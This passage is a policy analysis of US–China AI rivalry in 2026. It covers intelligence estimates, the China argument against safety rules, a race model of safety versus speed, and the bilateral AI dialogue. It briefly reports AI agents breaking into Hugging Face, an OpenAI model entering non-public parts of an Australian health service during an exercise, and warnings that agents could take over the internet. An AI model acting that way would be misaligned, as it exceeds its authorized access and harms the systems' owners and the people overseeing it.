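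This wording is restrained. It calls China a "competitor" that is "challenging" an advantage, and neither edition claimed that China was ahead. But the quoted passages are too vague to check. The missile gap estimates gave numbers of launchers by date, so it was possible to discover that they were wrong. The claim that China was "the most capable competitor" could be disproved only if another country took its place. There may be classified estimates with figures and dissents.

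In one case, a journalist rather than an official made the Chinese threat look larger. Defense One reported that Gabbard had described a "China-run" extortion operation that used an AI tool. The official text, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), attributes the operation only to "cyber actors" and does not name a country.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force on AI. The Senate had confirmed Clayton in July. Trump calls the group the Super Intelligence Force because he has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers AI in general, not only systems far more capable than humans.

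In *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, Riley (2026) writes that Clayton promised a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement. The Super Intelligence Force must plan for threats from AI while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and will consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

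Clayton will also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The official who oversees American estimates of Chinese AI will therefore also lead the policy they inform, which has advantages. In 1960 Allen Dulles could give Kennedy only the Soviet side of the missile comparison, but Clayton can ask for both the Chinese and American sides of the AI comparison. He can also see secret evidence that other policymakers lack, and can have his agencies check a company's claims about a Chinese project before anyone acts on them. Intelligence chiefs who stay out of policy may remain independent but be ignored.

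Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that Clayton has so far received "mostly positive marks" in Washington and that the task force is focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. That work doesn't depend much on how far behind China is.

Sherman Kent, who later ran the board that wrote the missile estimates, wrote in a 1949 book that intelligence officers have to be close enough to policy to know what it needs, but not so close that they lose their objectivity. William Casey, who directed the CIA under President Reagan, also advocated energetically for particular policies. Secretary of State George Shultz told Congress in 1987 that he had come to doubt the objectivity of some of the intelligence he was receiving. Shultz had often opposed Casey in policy disputes, so his word isn't decisive, but his doubts still mattered because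 an estimate is less useful once its readers suspect that it is advocacy.

Clayton has already taken a public position, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". When executives of leading AI companies proposed a coordinated slowdown, he said no American should think it a good strategy. An analyst who concluded that China was far behind, or was not trying to build AGI, would weaken the director's case. Analysts don't need an order to notice this. Joshua Rovner's account of politicization includes open pressure on intelligence chiefs, but here the chief is also the policymaker.

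The estimate would face pressure in both directions. Trump insists that the United States is leading, so a finding that China had caught up would also be unwelcome. The most convenient estimate for the administration is probably that America is slightly ahead, since a narrow lead supports both the claim of success and the demand for speed. Most independent measurements also show a narrow American lead. If the agencies reach the same conclusion, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they were being honest or trying to please the administration. No public evidence suggests that Clayton has tried to change an estimate.

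### Safeguards

A deputy with no part in the task force could approve estimates of Chinese AI in Clayton's place. Analysts could then reach an awkward conclusion without needing Clayton, its chief critic, to sign it. But the deputy would still work for Clayton, so this would help only if the agencies' usual protections also worked.

The oldest of these is the right to record dissent. In the missile gap, even the dissenting forecasts were far too high, but the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, so they had a reason to look for mistakes. There is less of this rivalry over AI. Almost any agency can use a strong Chinese program to justify its own AI budget, so the dissent would have to come from people whose agencies buy little. One candidate is the State Department's small intelligence bureau. In 2002 it correctly rejected the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear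 weapons program.

Dissent also requires that people who contradict the White House keep their jobs. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which drafts National Intelligence Estimates. A few weeks earlier, the council had contradicted the president's claims about links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said she was removing politicization. Whatever the motive, an analyst who doubts that China is in an AI race could reasonably take the dismissals as a warning.

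The analytic standards of the director's office would help with vague language if writers applied them to public claims. "China is about to catch up" has no date, measure or likelihood. A version that met the standards might read, "The best Chinese model available in December 2027 is likely to trail the best American one by less than three months on CAISI's tests." Readers could later check whether that forecast came true. The writers would also have to explain how much their judgment depended on guesses about unreleased models. However, the standards cover intelligence products, so they don't apply to speeches or to a White House task force report, even when the intelligence chief leads the task force.

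Outsiders can check claims about AI more easily than they could check claims about Soviet missiles. Anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, while only governments could look for launchers. AISI, Epoch AI and independent researchers like Raschka publish their own measurements. In 1960, RAND's analysts could not see the official estimates of Soviet missiles. An exaggerated claim about a released Chinese model is therefore unlikely to last for three years.

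The protection is weaker for closed and unreleased models, and private tests limit it even for open ones. A private test like PortBench is valuable because no developer has seen the questions, but outsiders must trust CAISI's reported results. CAISI could reduce that problem by giving the questions to AISI, which works for another government and has no stake in Lutnick's announcements. Any panel of outside reviewers would also need both members who expect to find China far behind and members who expect to find it close, unlike Team B, whose experts were like-minded.

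Net assessment is the most important safeguard against false claims of a gap, and CAISI comes closest to providing it. CAISI is instructed to assess American and foreign systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. A full assessment would also have to compare chips, electricity, unreleased models and how well each country's armed forces use the AI they have. Intelligence agencies can study the Chinese side, but private companies hold most of the information about the American side and would have to tell the government what their unreleased models can do. The Pentagon once had a unit for such work, the Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who now sits on Clayton's task force, ordered its closure and asked for a plan to rebuild it.

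Tracking the accuracy of forecasts would be much easier for AI than it was for missiles. The agencies needed almost four years to learn that their 1957 missile forecast was wrong, whereas forecasts about AI models can often be checked within months. In July 2026, some analysts expected K3 to change the gap within weeks, and by November that forecast could be checked. Moonshot's next flagship was 64 days behind at its release, compared with 95 for K3, so the gap had taken more than three months to narrow by one month.

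## The China argument against AI safety rules in the United States, 2024–2026

The size of the American lead matters in politics because opponents of AI safety rules often argue that the rules would waste it by slowing American companies but not Chinese ones. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, made the point in an essay that Transformer quotes: "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

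It is easier to show that people use this argument than that it changes decisions. It changed a decision only if the official would have chosen differently without it. An official who already had sufficient reasons may have mentioned China to make the decision more popular. Nobody can observe private motives, but the public record shows what reasons officials gave, when they gave them, and whether they worried about China when no safety rule was at stake.

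### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test, before releasing such a model, whether it could cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. According to Transformer, this was the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release.

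Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents also said the bill would burden start-ups and developers of open-weight models, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and his veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether people would use a model in risky settings. The first objection fits poorly with the China argument, because a bill that also covered smaller models would have burdened more American companies. But Newsom also worried that the bill could curtail innovation, so lobbyists who invoked China may have influenced him indirectly.

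A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Fear of China had grown since the veto because DeepSeek had released R1, but the new law required much less of companies. His decision to sign it suggests that the burden of a rule mattered more to him than the rivalry with China.

### The AI Action Plan

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. When David Sacks cited R1 as proof of a close race, he added that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" and that President Trump had been right to revoke it.

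DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, on the day of the revocation, so it cannot have caused the decision that Sacks used it to defend. Six months earlier, the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 extended this policy. It directed federal agencies to remove rules that hold back AI and to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. The plan also promised growth, jobs and protection for free speech. Lobbyists made a similar case against state laws. The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

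The plan imposed no safety duty on developers, but it supported testing by CAISI and government research on controlling AI systems. Its drafters evidently did not think all safety work would help China. They objected to obligations on companies, which Republicans have often opposed even in industries where China is not a serious competitor.

### The order that Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called in Wall Street executives to warn them about it. The White House drafted an executive order in response. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes the order as "a voluntary framework" under which companies would share new models with the government before releasing them.

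Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he wanted nothing to get in the way of that lead. He gave as a second reason that AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" (Mitchell, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, 2026). He also complained that the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

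There are signs that the industry persuaded Trump. Miller (2026), in *Trump Cancels AI Safety Executive Order After Tech Lobbying Efforts*, writes that Sacks led the opposition to the order by citing China, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg phoned that morning. Miller writes for a minor website, but aiscroll's *Trump Postpones AI Pre-Release Review Executive Order After Last-Minute Tech Lobbying* lists a Washington Post headline that also blamed last-minute lobbying. If these reports are right, Trump may have sincerely believed a warning from people who had other reasons to give it.

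On June 2, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version of the order without a ceremony. Companies may give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before its public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that officials get no power to approve or block a launch. O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) includes several reactions to the order. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. An analyst at the Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction but feared that the National Security Agency could use its discretion against companies the government disliked.

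It is unclear how much the text changed between May 21 and June 2. *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese military newspaper, reports that a version leaked to the press had allowed 90 days for review and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. Trump had feared that a review would help China, but the article interprets the order as part of an American drive for global dominance in AI.

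Trump's fear makes more sense the longer the review lasts. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, the average in Epoch AI's data. If every American model waited 30 days for review, the American lead in publicly released models would fall to about six months and stay there, because every release would be delayed equally and companies could build the next model while officials examined the last one. A 90-day wait would cut the lead to four months, and by some measures the best Chinese model is only three months behind. Trump's objection was therefore weak against a 30-day review but reasonable against a 90-day one, although companies could have declined to take part.

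The China argument more likely decided the postponement than either of the other two decisions. Trump gave it as his reason at the time, and he called off an event to which his staff had already invited executives. But the postponement gained opponents only twelve days and perhaps a shorter review. By August 3 the administration had finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, though the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents.

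### Selling chips to the rival

During the same period, the administration made it easier for China to buy American chips. Its AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, recommended stricter enforcement of chip controls. That same month, the administration told Nvidia it would again allow sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In December, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

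China has far less computing power than the United States, so these sales offered its developers what they most lacked. A president who thought that a month's delay could make the country lose the race would be unlikely to approve them. Sacks defended chip sales by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have to build its own. This position is coherent if the race is a long contest for customers, but a 30-day review would hardly matter in such a contest.

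The administration was also willing to hold back a leading American developer. It tried to label Anthropic a security risk and temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). These inconsistencies suggest that competition with China was one consideration among several, and that others sometimes outweighed it. They do not prove that anyone was insincere, since an administration contains people who disagree and Trump often decides case by case.

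### From "hoax" to guardrails

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and warned that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", although OpenAI had cited that pressure in its lobbying.

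The table shows Trump's position over the year. The September and November entries come from ABC News, ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Trump on limits | Trump on China |
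|---|---|---|
| May 21 | postponed the order | feared losing the American lead |
| June 2 | signed a voluntary version | – |
| September 13 | accepted some regulation but played down the need for it | feared ceding the American edge |
| September 14 | called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" | said only China was happy about opposition to AI |
| September 29 | signed an accord on audits, but said "I will never stifle" the technology | said the race had no "second place" |
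| early November | "I don't mind guardrails" | did not want "a deep second position" |

Trump's position went back and forth. He conceded the need for some regulation the day before he called the danger a hoax, and on the day he signed the accord he promised never to restrict AI. Still, his November remark left much more room for regulation than his remark in May, when he opposed anything that might get in the way of the U.S. lead. Taken literally, the November remark would permit any rule that did not leave the United States far behind. But he made it in a television interview and did not say which guardrails he meant.

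Domestic politics explains why Trump softened on AI safety rules better than changes in the American lead over China do. Data centers had provoked opposition in both parties, congressional elections were approaching, and after the elections Trump said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. The American lead had shrunk slightly between July and November, which should have made a president guided by fear of China more reluctant to accept rules.

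He also told the interviewer, wrongly, that China had no such restrictions. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many AI services to the public. These rules mostly cover political content and do little to prevent loss of control over AI, but they do delay releases. China already required a form of testing before release when opponents of SB 1047 warned that such a requirement would let China take the lead.

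### The White House accord

The September 29 agreement is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee at each company to read the audit reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

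Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. Some signers were already doing part of what they promised. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger. The text does leave room for law, suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time.

The companies signed exactly two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill requiring outside audits that Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed. An audit takes the same time whether it is voluntary or required by law, so fear of falling behind China cannot be the whole reason companies accept voluntary audits but fight mandatory ones. They also want to avoid lawsuits and fines. Companies could fairly answer that a voluntary audit is less of a handicap because they can drop it if a rival gets too close.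 But this also makes it a weaker safeguard, since companies are most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay, but the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and make it behave as intended. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it.

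Amodei takes the race with China seriously. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. He also rejects a general pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Unlike Andreessen, who sees the rivalry as a reason not to regulate at all, Amodei treats the lead as a limit on how long a company can wait.

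Amodei also wants laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposals, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Anthropic could gain from rules that it can afford more easily than smaller competitors can. But the delay also sets Anthropic back against rivals that are still training, which makes Amodei's concern more credible.

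The six-week delay probably has little effect on safety, because other companies are still training models and Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about one-sixteenth of its length. The delay also barely reduces the U.S. lead over China, because another American company can move to the front. A law that made every American company wait six weeks would improve safety more, but it would also reduce the lead more.

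Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that even this would fall far short. The AI Futures Project believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. The China argument is weak against a month of testing, but strong against the United States alone slowing down for that many years. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the United States should pause as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. If China refused and was determined to race, they would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

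## US–China talks on AI risk and the prospects for a slowing agreement, 2026

If the United States cannot slow down alone for long, it can gain much time only through an agreement with China to slow down. Critics of the race narrative argue that warnings about Chinese AGI make such an agreement harder to reach by leading each side to expect the worst of the other. People who issue these warnings can answer that governments rarely negotiate about a threat until it looks serious. The two countries began formal talks on AI risk in 2026, while President Trump was saying that the race had no second place, which provides some evidence on both claims.

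### How warnings could get in the way

A president who has told voters that China wants to dominate the world through AI cannot easily ask them to trust a Chinese promise to slow down. Opponents of the agreement could quote the president's own statements against it. Warnings of Soviet superiority similarly made SALT II harder to ratify.

The fear of cheating also grows with the advantage that cheating could bring. Arms control could tolerate small violations because a few hidden bombers would not have decided a war. But if the first country to build AGI gained a decisive advantage, a single hidden project would be enough to win it. Warnings about Chinese AGI usually claim both that China is close and that AGI would be decisive, and people who believe both claims will want nearly perfect verification.

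A government that thinks it is in a race has good reason to keep its research secret, but secrecy makes verification harder because it hides the evidence that the government is keeping an agreement. American testers can examine China's open-weight models now, but they might lose that access if Beijing decided it was in a race.

Warnings can also weaken advocates of caution on the other side. The Chinese participant in Shanghai made this complaint after the White House declared a race for "global dominance" in its AI plan. An official in Beijing who proposes restraint has to argue that the Americans might reciprocate, and the plan made that hard to believe. One remark is not enough to judge how strong the effect is, but the participant was in a position to notice it.

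### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents a mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed. Each team has some ability at building AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

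A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by going below *s* − *d*, for a payoff just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is higher than 1, because this is the highest level of safety that gives the rival no reason to overtake.

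| Lead | Safety at enmity 0.25 | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

At enmity 1, a leader with a lead of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5 and runs a 50 percent risk of disaster. If it chose 0.7 instead, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The rival would take that risk because it would gain nothing from the leader's success.

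The paper assumes that these beliefs about ability are correct, so applying it to a false gap narrative extends it. Suppose the lead is 0.5 but the leader believes it is only 0.1. At enmity 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and its mistaken belief raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 90 percent. A warning can also raise enmity by making a rival's victory sound worse. At enmity 0.5, the leader could take every precaution with its lead of 0.5, and the risk would be zero. If a warning persuades it that the lead is 0.1 and also raises its enmity to 1, the risk rises to 90 percent, provided it thinks the rival is just as hostile.

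If the leader makes the opposite mistake and overestimates its lead, it can lose the race. Suppose its lead is 0.1 but it believes the lead is 0.5. At enmity 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a rival that sees this can win with a level just under 0.4. The risk of disaster is then about 60 percent, compared with 90 percent if the leader had estimated its lead accurately, but the leader loses. A country that cared only about avoiding disaster might accept that, but the American officials who warn about China clearly would not.

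### When more information is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for two teams whose abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's ability, not even its own | 25% | 0% |
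| only its own ability | 50% | 33% |
| everyone's ability | 52% | 30% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's ability must assume it is as likely to win as its rival. Cutting safety improves its chances a little but adds risk in every case where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, because it would rarely win without cutting safety. When both teams know each other's ability as well as their own, a leader with a rival close behind has to give up nearly all its precautions. Full information can still be safer than partial information when enmity is low, as in the right-hand column, because a leader can then see that it has room to be careful.

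Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI may still be worthwhile despite this result, because governments will form some belief about the gap either way. Ignorance is safest in this example, but at enmity 1, accurate knowledge gives a 52 percent chance of disaster, while a leader that always believed the race was close, with a lead of 0.1, would run a risk of at least 90 percent. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about abilities can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

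### What an agreement would need

The paper mentions agreements as a way out of the race without working through one, but its payoffs can show how one might hold. If the teams race with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2 and the rival 0.1. If both agree to take full precautions, the leader still wins, and each side's payoff rises fivefold, to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the rival.

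However, the rival would be tempted to cheat, because secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.9 could let it win and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.9. Suppose inspectors catch cheating in time with probability *q*, and both sides then go back to racing. Cheating is then worth 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*, which is less than 0.5 only if *q* is above 0.5.

Whatever numbers go into this calculation, the chance of catching a cheat has to be greater than the rival's enmity. The size of the lead cancels out, as long as it is small enough for there to be a race. Inspectors who caught one cheat in four would be enough at enmity 0.2, but even catching 99 in 100 would not be enough at enmity 1, because the rival gets nothing from honoring the agreement.

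Only the follower's enmity matters here, because the leader wins either way and has no reason to cheat. If the United States is ahead, the agreement depends on how bad China thinks an American victory would be. American promises of "global dominance" could therefore damage a slowing agreement more than American claims that China is catching up. When there is no agreement, those claims mainly reduce the level of safety the leader thinks it can maintain and still win.

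Nobody can measure whether enmity is 0.5, and the real contest has more than two teams and no single finish line. Several companies compete inside each country, and an American company may cut corners because of competition from another American company. In the model, safety work also always slows development, although a developer may need some of it to make a product that customers can use. The model is more useful for seeing which beliefs matter than for predicting how likely a disaster is.

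### How warnings could help

Countries seldom negotiate limits on a capability their rival lacks. Washington and Moscow opened strategic arms talks in November 1969, when the Soviet missile force was catching up with the American one. In 1961, the Soviet Union had only four launchers. A president who believed that China was ten years behind in AI would have little reason to offer it anything. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) similarly interprets the September 2026 agreement as an acknowledgment that the Chinese are serious competition.

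This is an argument for accurate warnings about Chinese progress, and perhaps for slightly exaggerated ones. But warnings that both countries could lose control of AI seem to have done more to bring about the 2026 talks than warnings that China will win. In mid-September, shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their agenda. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Anthropic's chief executive had just called for slower development. Neither event was evidence that China was ahead.

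The other argument for warnings is that verifying an agreement requires intelligence. The agencies that would look for a secret Chinese AGI project would also check whether China was keeping a promise not to have one. The 1972 US–Soviet arms agreements relied on satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. A government that stopped watching its rival in order to seem friendly would make a slowing agreement less likely, because it could no longer verify one.

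The same methods could verify part of an AI agreement. The largest data centers use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so they are hard to hide from satellites, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. But a photograph of a data center does not show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To find out, monitors would need inspectors on site, tamper-proof records from the chips, or informants. Limits on new data centers would therefore be easier to verify than limits on training, and limits on research into better algorithms would be the hardest to verify.

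Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might let countries make commitments they could not later break. This would help only after someone had built AGI safely, so it cannot support the agreement that would be needed before then.

### How inflation spoils verification

Monitors rarely observe a violation directly. They see something suspicious and have to judge how likely an innocent explanation is, and their judgment depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose monitors notice 90 percent of real violations but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of cases without one. The table shows how confident they should be, after an alarm, that a violation occurred.

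| Belief in cheating before the alarm | Belief after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% |

Years of warnings that a rival is racing could raise an analyst's suspicion from the level in the second row to the level in the third. The analyst would then see the same ambiguous photograph as near-proof of cheating, and an agreement could collapse over a violation that had not happened. An analyst at the first row's level, who trusted the rival too much, could dismiss good evidence of a real violation.

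Both mistakes occurred, or nearly did, in the Cold War. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, based largely on seismic waves. American analysts had calibrated their estimates of explosive power at the Nevada test site, where the ground absorbs more of the energy than at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. They engaged in mirror imaging by assuming that Soviet rock behaved like American rock, so they overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. Seismologists pointed out the problem, and in 1988 the two countries let each other measure a test directly.

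Suspicions about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, were correct. In 1983, American satellites found it under construction where a missile defense treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials claimed for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted the violation. Someone who had drawn lessons only from the missile gap might have discounted the accusation.

Direct measurement settled the first dispute better than argument had. The equivalent for AI would be to let each side test the other's models or inspect its data centers. Both countries would resist, partly because inspectors can steal secrets. A government will resist harder if it believes it is in a race for the most important technology in history.

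### The September agreement

China's Commerce Ministry announced on September 24 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials of the two governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, so the dialogue was a first only for the trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the new talks to press for a way to report AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that American officials announced plans for this before the two leaders met.

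At the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, confirmed both. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' descriptions of the agreement, which differed. The White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to it, while the Chinese text kept "AI". Another exchange was promised "by November" in the American version and in November in the Chinese one.

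The two sides also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the announcement, China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" but wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

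Neither government defined an incident. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been short and that the two sides would take up specific questions in November. It proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would follow if it failed to do so. It also proposes giving more countries a say.

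A rule about failing to report would matter because governments have reasons to keep quiet. An American official who told Beijing that a model had escaped its developer's control would reveal both the model's abilities and the company's poor security. Gap warnings make such an admission riskier, since politicians in the other country could cite it as proof of a dangerous lead.

But staying silent about an incident could be worse. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, officials there could have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who thinks the two countries still don't agree on when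 to notify each other and how to respond.

### What happened in November

On October 8, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend. She told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also described the aim as protecting both countries and preventing misunderstandings between them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing before release or human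 oversight.

A week later the governments had still not announced a date. On November 24, Abiri (2026) was still writing about what the two sides should discuss next in the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, and the caption to his article described the session as set for November. The results that officials described that month came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19.

Trump told NBC afterward that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that neither country is supposed to begin a major military operation unless a person takes part in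 the decision.

The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention a military agreement. Xi may have agreed to one and left it out, or Bessent may have described a general remark as a commitment.

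| Subject | American officials | Chinese officials and state media |
|---|---|---|
| name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence" | "AI" |
| purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits, without global governance | to exchange views on risks and benefits, with a central role for the UN |
| topics | testing before release, human oversight, uncontrollable agents, weapons for non-state groups | risks and benefits |
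| result in Shenzhen | "minimum guardrails" and humans in major military decisions | coordination on security risks and human control of AI |

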